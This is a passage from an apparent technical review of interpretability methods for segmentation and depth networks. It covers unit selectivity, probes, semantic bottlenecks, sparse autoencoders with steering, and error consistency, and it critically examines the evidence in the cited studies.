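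You et al. studied a convolutional network that Hu et al. had also used in their mask experiments. On NYU-v2 test images, the average selectivity of units in two layers near the output was 0.43 with a ResNet-50 encoder and 0.47 with a larger encoder, SENet-154. Random responses would give about 1/3, because the largest of 64 random values between 0 and 1 is close to 1 while the others average about 0.5. Ordinary units are therefore only slightly more selective than chance. This comparison favors the trained network, because an untrained network's responses would not be random numbers. Distance also correlates with position in most photographs, so a unit that responded to the bottom of the frame would appear to prefer short distances.

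To raise selectivity, the researchers assigned each unit a bin and added a term to the training loss:

$$L_{\text{assign}} = -\lambda\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{|R_k^{d_k}| - |\bar R_k^{-d_k}|}{|R_k^{d_k}| + |\bar R_k^{-d_k}|}$$

*K* is the number of units in the layer, $d_k$ is the bin assigned to unit *k*, and $\bar R_k^{-d_k}$ is the unit's average response in all other bins. They calculated this for each layer they wanted to change, with λ = 0.1. Rewarding selectivity for whichever bin a unit preferred worked less well. The preferred bin is often missing from a small batch of training images, so the reward pushes the unit towards another one. Some units also stopped responding altogether.

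| Network | Selectivity (test) | Delta-1 share | Absolute relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 0.43 | 0.849 | 0.124 |
| ResNet-50, assigned bins | 0.75 | 0.861 | 0.119 |
| SENet-154, ordinary | 0.47 | 0.874 | 0.111 |
| SENet-154, assigned bins | 0.77 | 0.882 | 0.109 |

Accuracy rose in both networks but fell in a stronger one, where the delta-1 share dropped from 0.885 to between 0.880 and 0.882 on NYU-v2, and from 0.963 to between 0.959 and 0.961 on KITTI. The assignment term uses the true depths, so it gives the middle of the network extra supervision, much like HED's side outputs. This supervision may explain the gains better than readability does, particularly since the less successful version of the term also raised the ResNet-50 network's delta-1 share, to 0.857.

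You et al. intervened on single units, which most studies of them do not do. When they switched off the ordinary network's 128 units one after another, accuracy fell much faster if they started with the most selective. They also replaced every unit's activation at each pixel with that unit's average training response at the pixel's true depth. In the networks with assigned bins, this raised the delta-1 share from 0.861 to 0.947 (ResNet-50) and from 0.882 to 0.927 (SENet-154), so the later layers use these units to estimate depth.

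The ordinary networks' scores fell from 0.849 to 0.779 and from 0.874 to 0.856, even though the replacement supplied the correct depth. This is probably because their units also carry other information, perhaps about boundaries or surfaces, which the averages erased.

A depth-selective unit's activation shows only which distance the network has predicted, not how the network arrived at it. In one example, a slightly altered image caused large errors, and a unit assigned to depth bin 11 was active where the network wrongly predicted that bin. You et al. say this explains the mistakes, but the unit is close to the output, so its activation does little more than repeat the wrong prediction.

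### What a probe can and cannot show

A property may be spread over many units, in which case no single one will match it well. A linear probe looks at all of a layer's units together. For depth, it predicts

$$\hat d_p = w \cdot h_p + b$$

where $h_p$ is the list of activations at position *p*, and *w* and *b* are the probe's trained weights. If the predictions are good on new images, the layer contains depth information in a form that a weighted sum can read. A more complex probe can find information in other forms, but it can also do more of the work itself. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) recommends comparing probes of increasing strength for this reason.

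The main weakness is that a network need not use what a probe can decode. Take a layer with two units, where the first holds 3 and the second holds 4, and suppose the output layer gives the second a weight of zero. A probe can read the second unit perfectly, but changing it has no effect on the output. To find out whether the information matters, a researcher can remove the probe's direction from the activations,

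$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\,w$$

and run the rest of the network. With *w* = (0, 1), the activations (3, 4) become (3, 0) and the output stays the same. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026) describes this as the test of whether behaviour depends on a probed property.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, show the same gap. According to *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026), an earlier study by Fu and colleagues found that these models' visual features contain depth information that is lost when the models write their answers. Performance on depth was 21.7% worse in text than in the features.

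A failed probe is also inconclusive. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) probed 14 frozen encoders and retrained each probe 1,000 times on shuffled answers to measure chance performance. Where the real probes did no better than chance, the paper concludes only that probes on averaged features recovered little, since the information could be present in a form they miss.

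A network with random weights provides another baseline. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) probed a vision transformer layer by layer for boundaries and depth. The best linear depth probe, at layer 8, had an average error of 0.875 metres, compared with about 1.07 metres for a network with random weights. (The paper calls this a 23% reduction, but the two figures imply 18%.) A probe can therefore get a fair amount of its accuracy from untrained features, partly because position in the frame predicts depth.

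In the same study, a larger nonlinear probe did worse, with an error of 0.92 metres. The paper takes this as evidence that depth is mainly available to a linear readout. But it also reports that the larger probe overfitted, and an overfitted probe is poor evidence about how the features are organised.

### Depth cues in pretrained encoders

Most of the probed encoders were trained without depth labels. *DepthCues* tests whether 20 pretrained models contain the cues that people use to judge depth. Each cue has its own task, and the researchers chose the best of four layers for each model. Of the four models shown in the table, only Depth Anything V2 was trained to estimate depth. CLIP learned to match images with captions, and CroCo learned to reconstruct one view of a scene from another.

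| Cue | Task for the probe | CLIP | CroCo | DINOv2 | Depth Anything V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height in the frame | Locate the horizon | 27.6 | 56.6 | 79.1 | 83.7 |
| Light and shadow | Does this shadow belong to this object? | 62.5 | 78.3 | 84.0 | 84.7 |
| Occlusion | Is this object partly hidden? | 58.4 | 69.2 | 79.9 | 81.0 |
| Perspective | Locate the vanishing point | 58.4 | 74.5 | 94.5 | 96.9 |
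| Size | Is object A larger than B in reality? | 68.4 | 75.6 | 83.6 | 83.5 |
| Texture gradient | Which patch of a textured plane is closer? | 66.7 | 92.4 | 80.3 | 90.0 |
| *None (depth itself)* | *Predict depth on NYU-v2, delta-1 share* | *44.2* | *68.0* | *87.8* | *94.1* |

All values are percentages, and guessing would give about 50% on the four tasks with two possible answers. People scored about 95% on a sample. CroCo's high texture score fits its training, since matching two views of a surface requires using fine detail. Training on depth doesn't guarantee high cue scores, since MiDaS averaged lower than DINO, DeiT and SigLIP, none of which were trained on depth.

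Models that scored higher on the cues also estimated depth more accurately, with a rank correlation of about 0.95 between average cue score and depth accuracy across all 20 models. Cue scores correlated much less with ImageNet classification accuracy, so general quality alone doesn't explain the link with depth accuracy. Architecture might explain some of it, because all five convolutional classifiers are among the seven models with the lowest cue scores.

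This correlation does not show that the models infer depth from these cues. Some tasks also test something other than the cue. To judge which of two objects is larger in reality, a probe could rely on the fact that vans are larger than cars, without comparing their sizes in the image. When van Dijk and de Croon shrank the cars in MonoDepth's input images, the change in size did not affect its depth estimates. A model whose depth estimates don't depend on size could still pass this probe's task.

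The researchers also tried to improve depth estimates by fine-tuning models on the cue tasks. For DINOv2, this lowered the delta-1 share from 87.8% to 87.1%. The share rose, to 88.5%, only when a probe received both the original and fine-tuned features. Pairing the original features with random noise instead gave 87.6%, so the fine-tuned features helped, though by less than a percentage point.

*DepthCues* used nonlinear probes because linear ones did worse on all six tasks. For shadows, a linear probe scored close to chance with both DINOv2 and Depth Anything V2, so it could not detect information that the nonlinear probe could.

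For segmentation, Paulke, Hansen and colleagues asked in *Local Concept Embeddings in the Context of Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) whether encoders that separate classes more clearly are more useful. They trained a U-Net's encoder on unlabelled Cityscapes images in three ways, then froze it. For each class in each image, they fitted a direction in the encoder's features that reproduced the outline of that class, such as the cars in one street. If the encoder keeps classes apart, the directions for cars should form one cluster and those for people another.

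| Pretraining task | Distance between classes relative to distance within them | Segmentation, mean IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Remove noise from images | 5.35 | 0.457 |
| Match two altered versions of an image (Barlow Twins) | 2.95 | 0.421 |
| Tell where in an image a patch came from | 2.88 | 0.349 |

Paulke and colleagues report a strong correlation between class separation and segmentation accuracy, but they compared only three encoders, whose rankings on the two measures would match by chance one time in six. The gaps between encoders also don't match, since the last two separate the classes almost equally well but differ twice as much in mean IoU as the first two. The correlation is a reasonable hypothesis to test with more encoders.

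### Segmentation through named channels

Researchers study single units and train linear probes to explain a network after training, but some prefer to design the network to be interpretable. Losch, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Semantic Bottlenecks*, point out that many attribution methods are unfaithful to the network and that their accuracy is hard to measure. If all information instead has to pass through channels with known meanings, those channels are part of the computation, and nobody has to reconstruct it afterwards. Researchers can also edit a channel to test a possible explanation for an error.

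Explaining finished networks is useful partly because they are the ones already in use, and a redesigned network may work differently. Redesigning a network to be readable also requires someone to choose and label the concepts in advance, whereas researchers studying a finished network can find features that nobody had thought of.

Losch and colleagues first built a semantic bottleneck in 2019, in *Interpretability Beyond Classification Output*. They chose 70 concepts relevant to street scenes: 11 materials, such as glass and brick, and 59 parts, such as car wheels and building windows. Construction takes three steps:

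1. Start with a trained segmentation network and freeze it.
2. Train a 1 by 1 convolution to turn the activations of one layer into 70 concept scores at each position, using labelled images from Broden+, a successor to Broden.
3. Insert these 70 channels into the network and retrain all the layers after them, which now receive nothing else.

The 2021 study applied this to two networks and gives the following mean IoU on Cityscapes:

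| Position of the bottleneck | Channels it replaces | PSPNet | MS-OCRNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | – | 77.6 | 79.6 |
| After stage 3 | 512 | 76.4 | 78.2 |
| After stage 4 | 1,024 | 77.4 | 77.8 |
| After stage 5 | 2,048 | – | 77.3 |
| After PSPNet's pyramid module | 4,096 | 74.7 | – |

The bottleneck lowers the score by 0.2 to 2.9 points. In the 2019 version, placing it just before the last layer lowered the score much more, to 65.1, compared with 76.2 for a PSPNet that had the same extra training. The score also fell with fewer channels. With the bottleneck after the pyramid module, it was 76.4 with 377 concepts, 72.8 with 70, 65.1 with 36 and 26.0 with 6.

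Editing the channels had mostly sensible effects. When Losch and colleagues set all positive scores for building parts to zero in the bottleneck after the fourth block, IoU for buildings fell from 91.4 to 0.0, while IoU for cars hardly changed (93.9 to 93.2). IoU for walls understandably fell too, from 51.4 to 2.8. Removing the car parts also reduced IoU for trucks from 81.1 to 5.6, so the network recognised trucks largely by parts labelled as car parts.

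### Depth from four versions of an image

Abidin, Dimas and Iakovidis (2026), in *Self-Supervised Perceptually Interpretable Monocular Depth Estimation*, divide the input instead of the middle of the network. Their design, PIMDE, converts a photograph into four greyscale maps. Two contain colour contrasts, red against green and blue against yellow. The other two come from brightness, one with its broad light and dark areas and the other with its finest detail. Each map goes to its own branch, and all the branches have the same architecture. Every branch outputs a complete map of inverse depth (1 divided by distance), and the final answer is a weighted average with fixed weights:

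$$\hat d = \sum_{i=1}^{4} \omega_i\,\hat d_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{4} \omega_i = 1$$

The network learns from video without depth labels. On KITTI its absolute relative error is 0.121, which Abidin and colleagues describe as comparable to established methods. Their comparison omits *R-MSFM* (2021), the network on which they based the branches. *R-MSFM* has an error of 0.112 when its encoder starts from ImageNet weights and 0.126 when it starts from random ones. Abidin and colleagues do not specify their own starting weights, so the readable design's error is either about 8% higher or about 4% lower than that of *R-MSFM* with the same type of starting weights.

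PIMDE has 15.3 million weights, compared with 3.8 million, and needs about eight times as much computation per image. *Signal Scaffolding* (2026) lists a recent network with only 3.0 million weights and an error of 0.107. PIMDE's root mean square error is 2.41 metres, half that of Monodepth2, but its relative error is worse than Monodepth2's. The researchers may have calculated the root mean square error differently, for example over a shorter range of distances.

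Abidin and colleagues measured each branch's contribution by removing it and recording the change in the final map. Removing the fine-detail branch caused the largest relative change (0.379), followed by blue-yellow (0.352), light-dark (0.244) and red-green (0.225). Fine detail mattered most around object boundaries. However, if the other weights stay the same, the change is $\omega_i \hat d_i$, the branch's own depth map multiplied by its weight, so the test describes the sum correctly but adds little to what we already know from the formula.

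The branches are also more alike than their names suggest. Networks trained on a single map had errors of 0.126 for fine detail, 0.128 for blue-yellow, 0.134 for red-green and 0.139 for light-dark, compared with 0.121 for the network trained on all four. A blue-yellow picture of a street still shows where each car meets the road and how large the car looks. Each branch can therefore use almost any of the ordinary depth cues, and the design doesn't show which ones it uses. Abidin and colleagues acknowledge that their maps are not complete geometric cues.

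### What else a named channel carries

The same doubt applies to semantic bottlenecks. A channel named "wheel" holds a number at each position, and later layers can use every detail of that number, including detail unrelated to wheels. Suppose the scores for wheel, window and door are 8, 2 and 1 at one position and 8, 1 and 2 at another. Both positions clearly show a wheel, but the small differences in the window and door scores could still give later layers information that the channel names don't describe.

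When Losch and colleagues put a softmax on the bottleneck after PSPNet's pyramid module, mean IoU fell from 74.7 to 43.0. A softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so both positions in the example would become more than 99% wheel and look almost identical. Later layers had evidently relied on more than which concept was present. Some of the drop may have come from training, though, because a softmax with near-certain outputs passes back very little training signal.

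Their comparison of concepts supports the same conclusion. With few channels, relevant concepts gave clearly better accuracy than irrelevant ones, such as parts of furniture, but from 86 channels on the difference was negligible. If a network can segment streets using channels named after furniture, its later layers must be using those channels for something other than furniture. The names can also be loose descriptions of what the channels detect. One channel was trained to detect human hair, but when the researchers compared it with labelled images, it matched "person" slightly better than "hair".

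Losch and colleagues also built a stricter bottleneck, in which only one channel in each group can be active at any position and its value is always 1. This leaves no room for small differences in scores. With a single group of 50 channels after the pyramid module, the network used 40 of them and scored 77.5, almost the same as the original PSPNet. The channels have no names until someone inspects them, and they mostly turned out to match the Cityscapes classes themselves. A channel that means "road" is easy to read, but it doesn't explain why the network classifies a pixel as road.

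The replacement test by You and colleagues could be adapted to check named channels directly. A researcher could overwrite each concept score with a standard value for "present" or "absent", taken from human labels, and run the remaining layers. If segmentation stayed accurate, the named concepts would provide most of the information those layers need. A large drop in accuracy, like the one in the ordinary depth networks, would suggest that the channels had been carrying other information.

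## Sparse autoencoders and interventions on internal features

A channel named "wheel" can carry information unrelated to wheels. Ordinary units are even harder to name because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a network can learn more features than it has units by letting the features' activation patterns overlap (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, 2026).

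Suppose a layer has two units but has to represent three features. A wheel activates the units in the proportions (1, 0), a leaf in (0, 1) and a window in (0.6, 0.8). The first unit responds to wheels and windows, and the second to leaves and windows. Later layers can still tell the three features apart, as long as the features rarely occur at the same position.

### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites activations

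A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such features as separate latents, usually many more than the layer has units. Researchers train it on activations from a finished network, which they leave unchanged. For the list of activations *h* at one position, it computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder weights $W_{\text{enc}}$ give every latent a score. The top-k step keeps the *k* highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one latent's direction, meaning the pattern of activation it stands for. The decoder multiplies each active latent's direction by its score and adds up the results. Training minimises the reconstruction loss

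$$L = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2$$

Suppose the encoder weights in the example equal the three directions, the constant terms *b* are zero, and *k* is 1. The activations (2.6, 4.3) give scores of 2.6 for wheel, 4.3 for leaf and 0.6 × 2.6 + 0.8 × 4.3 = 5 for window. The top-k step keeps only the window latent, so the reconstruction is 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) and the loss is 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25. Without that step, the reconstruction would be (5.6, 8.3) and the loss would be 25.

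The method assumes that few features are present at once. If a wheel of strength 3 really appears behind leaves of strength 4, the activations are (3, 4), and this autoencoder activates the window latent instead of the wheel and leaf latents.

Some autoencoders replace the top-k step with a penalty on the total activity of the latents. Others use BatchTopK, which keeps the highest scores across a whole batch of positions, so a complicated patch can have more than *k* active latents and a plain patch can have fewer.

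### Changing a latent

Each latent has a direction in the original activations, so a researcher can change its value and run the rest of the network. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) do this while keeping whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. They store the error $h - \hat h$, edit the latents, decode the edited list and add the error back. With $z'$ for the edited latents, this amounts to

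$$h' = h + W_{\text{dec}}(z' - z)$$

The activation changes only along the directions of the edited latents. Switching off the window latent turns (2.6, 4.3) into (−0.4, 0.3), and doubling it gives (5.6, 8.3). Researchers call such changes steering. Stevens and colleagues report suppressing features such as "sand" or "grass" in a segmentation while preserving the rest of the scene. But if the autoencoder missed part of what the network encodes about grass, adding back the error leaves that part in place.

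### Contours and depth cues in DINOv2

In the largest study of latents for dense prediction, *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder on the output of DINOv2. The autoencoder represents each patch's 768 activations using 8 of its 32,000 latents. After training on 1.4 million photographs, it reconstructed more than 88% of the variance.

To find out which latents matter for a task, the researchers used linear heads, which have the same form as linear probes. Replacing the activations with their reconstruction splits the output into one term per latent:

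$$y \approx \sum_i z_i\,(w \cdot d_i), \qquad \text{importance}_i = \bar z_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

Here *w* is the head's list of weights, $d_i$ is the direction of latent *i*, and $\bar z_i$ is its average activation. A latent with an average activation of 0.5 and a product $w \cdot d_i$ of 2.2 has an importance of 1.1. Because the head is linear, switching that latent off lowers the average output by exactly 1.1.

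Ranking latents by an average over images can miss a latent that determines the output in a few rare images. It can also give a high rank to a latent that is equally active everywhere, which only adds the same constant to every output. DINOv2 has three latents that are active across the whole dataset, and they encode whether a patch lies on the left, on the right or at the bottom.

The 50 most important latents for segmentation were all active along object contours, such as an animal's ears, the edge of a tower or the spines of a sea urchin. A linear head must classify each patch from that patch's features alone, and a signal that only marked borders would not distinguish an ear from a tower, so these latents probably also carry information about the object.

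Where a latent is active also doesn't reveal what it depends on, as the same study found for classification. Some of the most important latents for classes such as rabbit and fox were active everywhere except on the animal. From a heatmap, they would seem to detect background, but their activity vanished when the researchers removed the animal. The evidence that the other latents detect contours comes mainly from where they are active, so they need a similar test.

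Fel and colleagues edited photographs and recorded how this changed the activity of the 100 latents most important for depth. Local blurring suppressed shadows, an edge-preserving filter kept contours, and a filter that passes only fine detail emphasised perspective lines. The latents fell into three main families, which responded to perspective, to shadows and gradual changes in light, and to abrupt changes in fine detail, such as the border between a textured and a smooth region. Some latents responded to several of these cues.

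The three families do not include height in the frame, a cue MonoDepth relied on heavily. The edits could hardly have revealed it, because none of them moves anything within the picture. DINOv2 does encode position. A linear decoder located patches almost perfectly from the activations of layers up to the eighth. Accuracy fell sharply after that, but a coarse two-dimensional signal remained in the final layers.

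The study kept the DINOv2 encoder frozen and added no trained decoder, so its results describe the features DINOv2 makes available to a segmentation or depth network. A trained decoder can combine features nonlinearly and across patches, so it may depend on different ones.

### Matching latents between patient groups

Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli (2026) studied complete segmentation networks in *Med-SegLens*. They trained SegFormer and U-Net separately on four sets of brain MRI scans: 1,251 from adults with glioma (a type of brain tumour), 99 from children with glioma, 60 from glioma patients in sub-Saharan Africa, and 576 from healthy people. In the tumour scans, the networks labelled the dead core, the enhancing tumour (the part that contrast agent brightens) and the oedema. They then trained an autoencoder on one middle layer of each network, with 16 latents per unit in the layer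 and an average of 32 latents active.

The numbering of latents is arbitrary, so latent 5 in one autoencoder may correspond to latent 900 in another. To pair them, the researchers compared encoder weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The Hungarian algorithm then found the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They repeated this for the decoder weights. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.8. For SegFormer, the shares were:

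| | Children | Sub-Saharan Africa | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 58.9% | 43.2% | 36.1% |
| Children | – | 33.9% | 28.9% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | – | – | 19.2% |

Ahmed and colleagues suggest that different scanners and image quality explain the low overlap with the sub-Saharan set. But they did not retrain the network and autoencoder on the same patients from different random starting weights. Autoencoders can learn different latents even from identical data, so some of the 41% of latents that adults and children do not share may not reflect differences between the patients. The training sets also differ in size by a factor of about 20, but size can't fully explain the low overlap, since the healthy set is fairly large and also had low overlap.

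In a comparison with three other matching methods, the new method scored 100% for agreement between the encoder and decoder pairings. The comparison is less impressive than it looks because the method keeps only latents for which the two pairings agree, which guarantees that score.

A feature-swapping experiment has a similar flaw. Ahmed and colleagues gave the same activations to the adult and paediatric autoencoders, then replaced the adult values of the shared latents with the paediatric ones. The latents' activation maps stayed largely the same. When they swapped unshared latents, the maps became diffuse or empty. They call this causal evidence that shared latents are transferable mechanisms. However, a latent's score comes from multiplying the activations by its encoder weights, and shared latents have similar encoder weights by definition. Similar maps were therefore almost guaranteed,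 and they provide little evidence of how the network segments tumours.

Steering is a better test because it measures the effect on the segmentation. In the SegFormer trained on adults, steering "adult-specific" latents changed Dice strongly on adult scans and less on the other two tumour sets. Steering the latents shared by all four groups had about as little effect as steering random ones. The researchers say this is because the shared latents mostly encode anatomy, background and boundaries. They conclude that population-specific latents are responsible when a network fails on a new group.

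The random control undermines this conclusion. The least similar pair of groups shares 19.2% of latents, so all the groups together can share no more than that, and the paper treats the rest as population-specific. A random selection should therefore be mostly population-specific latents, yet steering it had very little effect. Something else must explain the strong effect of the chosen adult latents, perhaps how active they are or how closely they relate to tumours.

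### Steering failed segmentations

For each tumour set, Ahmed and colleagues selected SegFormer's 60 worst segmentations and multiplied the most active latents by factors of up to 5. This recovered 70.6% of the adult cases, 60.0% of the paediatric cases and 63.3% of the sub-Saharan ones. They compared steering with two standard ways of cleaning up a finished segmentation, one based on connected regions and the other on removing uncertain predictions. The mean Dice scores, in percent, were:

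| Method | Adults | Children | Sub-Saharan Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 25.3 | 58.8 | 59.2 |
| Connected-region filter | 25.7 | 47.4 | 55.7 |
| Uncertainty filter | 27.5 | 47.5 | 56.4 |
| Steering | 43.0 | 62.0 | 63.8 |

Steering did best in all three groups. But the average gain for children was only 3.2 points, so the 60% of cases that count as recovered must include many small improvements. The latents that helped were mostly background ones, and amplifying them removed false tumour regions. The comparison doesn't include a control that amplifies other, equally active latents.

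The largest improvement came on children's scans, where the adult network marked far too much oedema. The researchers steered the oedema latents either by adding a constant or by multiplying them.

| Method | Oedema Dice | Oedema precision | Mean Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 39.4 | 22.2 | 67.8 |
| Connected-region filter | 60.0 | 26.2 | 69.3 |
| Uncertainty filter | 39.6 | 22.4 | 68.0 |
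| Adding a constant to latents | 74.2 | 73.7 | 76.9 |
| Multiplying latents | 52.3 | 29.1 | 70.6 |

Results on these scans improved from 39.4 to 74.2, but the connected-region filter alone achieved more than half of that gain. Multiplication, which changes a latent only where it is active, did worse than the filter. Adding a constant changes the activations by the same amount at every position, even where the latent was inactive. If the later layers were linear, this would lower the oedema score by a fixed amount across the whole image. Lowering that score directly at the output would therefore have been a simple and important baseline.

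The connected-region filter's average Dice of 60.0% is also higher than its average precision of 26.2% should allow. On any single image, Dice cannot exceed 2*P*/(1 + *P*), where *P* is the precision, so average Dice should be at most 41.5%. The researchers must have averaged the two scores by different rules. For example, they may have given a perfect Dice score to slices where neither the annotators nor the network marked any oedema. Under that rule, a network could raise its average Dice a lot just by marking less oedema.

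Ahmed and colleagues chose the steering strength by trying values from −100 to 100 and comparing the results with the true labels, which a hospital would not have for new patients. They describe this as an analysis only and suggest using signals such as predicted lesion size in practice. The gains were small in the opposite direction, from children to adults. Adding a constant raised oedema Dice from 45.2 to 49.3 but lowered mean Dice from 70.6 to 69.2, while multiplication raised oedema Dice to 48.5 and mean Dice to 71.4.

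In another experiment, steering recovered 47% of 2,844 adult cases with an oedema Dice below 50%. The accompanying table probably covers a different set of cases, because its average starting score is 65.8%, which is impossible if every case is below 50%.

These experiments show that the chosen latents influence how much oedema SegFormer marks. The latents may not be the reason the network does badly on children's scans, though, because any direction that lowers the oedema score might have helped.

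### A U-Net with hardly any tumour activity

Ahmed and colleagues added up the activity of each network's latents on 100 adult cases. Tumour-related latents accounted for 28.8% of the total in SegFormer but only 2.8% in U-Net. They conclude that U-Net relies almost exclusively on background latents. If so, it is unclear how U-Net finds tumours.

The autoencoder covers a single middle layer, and U-Net's skip connections may carry tumour features past it. SegFormer's decoder also draws on several encoder stages, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

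The two middle layers may not be comparable either. In tests of a SegFormer's early, middle and late layers, the early latents were diffuse and the late ones concentrated on the tumour. If the chosen U-Net layer resembles an early SegFormer layer, a low share is unsurprising.

Total activity is also a poor measure of importance because it ignores the weights in the next layer. A tumour latent with an activity of 3 and a weight of 50 contributes 150, while background latents with a total activity of 97 and weights of 1 contribute 97.

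The automatic labels could hide tumour information too. They depend largely on how much of a latent's activity falls inside each region that annotators drew. Some of SegFormer's middle-layer latents are less active inside the tumour, much as some DINOv2 latents are active everywhere except on the animal. Such a latent carries information about where the tumour is, but the labelling procedure would tend to classify it as a background latent.

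Switching off the U-Net's tumour latents and measuring Dice would show whether the 2.8% matters. The published steering results for U-Net are limited to one figure, where amplifying the relevant latents helped both from adults to children and from children to adults. In SegFormer, going from adults to children required suppressing oedema latents, so the two networks may not fail for the same reason.

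### An autoencoder inside the segmenter

In *SegCompass*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) make the autoencoder part of the segmenter. The user gives an instruction that requires some reasoning, such as "segment the mug nearest the sink". A vision-language model first writes out its reasoning, and the autoencoder encodes that model's hidden activations using 65,536 latents. The researchers trained and froze the autoencoder beforehand. Further layers combine the active latents into up to six heatmaps, which guide a mask decoder.

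Accuracy does not seem to drop. On the test set of ReasonSeg, a benchmark for such instructions, the average IoU was 64.2, slightly above 63.6 for VisionReasoner, the best competitor in the comparison. The image positions with the most latent activity also covered the requested object much better than randomly chosen positions did.

Lu and colleagues call the design a "white-box" connection between reasoning and mask. This overstates its transparency, because the queries that produce the heatmaps combine the latents with activations taken straight from the language model, so information can bypass the autoencoder. Their main ablations change the training objective, the image encoder and the reward but always keep the autoencoder, so they don't measure how much the masks depend on it.

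### Objections to sparse autoencoders

Fel and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary autoencoders learn different latents from one run to the next. If a latent for "shadow" appears in one run but not another, that casts doubt on whether the network itself has a separate shadow feature. To make the latents more consistent, they require each latent's direction to be a weighted average of real activations, using 128,000 cluster centres to approximate those activations. This makes the latents more reproducible, but a more constrained method will give more consistent results whether or not they describe the network correctly.

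Even a stable set of latents can have other defects. Barez and colleagues warn that latents may collapse, duplicate or absorb one another. With absorption, a "wheel" latent might stay inactive on bicycles because a "bicycle" latent already represents their wheels, so switching off "wheel" would leave bicycle wheels represented in the model. Cirillo and colleagues add that the set may not have a latent for the concept a researcher wants to study.

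Good reconstruction is weak evidence that an autoencoder's latents are meaningful. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) used 909,873 CT and MRI images to train sparse autoencoders on two foundation models, BiomedParse and DINOv3, and on a copy of BiomedParse with random weights. Depending on the settings, the autoencoders reconstructed 89 to 94% of the variance for BiomedParse, 65 to 84% for DINOv3 and 59 to 92% for the random network.

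Classifiers recognised anatomy better from the trained networks' latents than from the random network's. Their AUC (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) reached about 0.82 for BiomedParse and 0.85 for DINOv3 at the best settings, but at most 0.65 for the random network. Latents can therefore reflect something the network has learned, although reconstruction alone would not reveal it. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) also found DINOv2 latents competitive for classifying images unlike the training data.

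Researchers usually name a latent by looking at the images that activate it most, but the choice of images can mislead them. Stevens and colleagues searched DINOv2 for a latent that responded to pictures of Brazil and found one, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most were of lamps. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue that selecting images above an activation threshold favours those that barely exceed it, so a small change in the threshold can change the latent's apparent meaning. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) points out that top images may also fail to explain a latent that activates in one part of an image because of something in another part.

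Zhou and colleagues instead generate images with a diffusion model, guided by the latent's activation. This avoids the threshold, but the result also depends on what the diffusion model tends to generate. Wesp and colleagues had a model name each latent from a set of images. To check the names, they gave a second copy of that model the same images and five candidate descriptions. It picked the right description for 83 of 100 DINOv3 latents and 70 of 100 BiomedParse latents, compared with 20 expected by chance. They tested only the 100 latents per model with the highest consistency scores, so the average latent is probably harder to name.

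The most basic objection is that features may not be directions. Fel and colleagues found that their latents' directions are more alike than random ones, and that some pairs are nearly opposite, such as those for white and black shirts. They propose that each activation is a sum of several weighted averages, for example one that places a patch near "rabbit" among animals and another that places it near "brown" among colours. This fits the architecture, because each attention head outputs a weighted average and a layer adds up the outputs of its heads. The researchers say their measurements are compatible with the idea but don't prove it. If they are right, moving far along one latent's direction takes the activations outside the region that the network normally uses, so results from very strong steering are hard to interpret.

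### The missing circuits

A latent describes one place in the network, so a full explanation would also have to connect latents or units across layers. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) defines a circuit as a small subset of a model's components or connections that can recover much of the model's performance on a task, under a stated intervention and test. No published study appears to trace such a circuit through a complete segmentation or depth network.

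The nearest example is a demonstration by Cirillo and colleagues on a six-layer convolutional autoencoder, which takes noisy images 32 pixels wide and reconstructs them. They estimated how much the reconstruction error *M* would change if they set a layer's activations *h* to zero:

$$\Delta M \approx \frac{\partial M}{\partial h} \cdot (0 - h)$$

Layers 1, 5 and 6 had the highest estimates (0.00058, 0.00059 and 0.00089), so the researchers called these three the circuit. But if the autoencoder is a plain chain of layers, as such networks usually are, every layer is necessary. If layer 3 were set to zero, for example, the output would no longer depend on the image. The estimate misses this because it uses the gradient, which describes the effect of a very small change rather than of deleting a whole layer.

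## Error patterns: comparison with people and tests of failure explanations

A network's mistakes also contain evidence about how it works. If two networks have the same score but fail on different images, they must process at least some images differently. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure of this for image classifiers, called error consistency:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

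Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images on which both classifiers are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance from their accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$. Suppose two classifiers each get 90 of 100 images right. They would agree on 82 images by chance. If six of each classifier's ten errors are on the same images, they agree on 92, and κ is 0.10/0.18, or 0.56.

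Convolutional classifiers agreed with one another more than people did, but their agreement with people was close to zero on line drawings and on images with conflicting shape and texture. *LAION-C* (2025), a newer benchmark of unusual images, reports values between 0.15 and 0.45 for agreement between people and more recent models.

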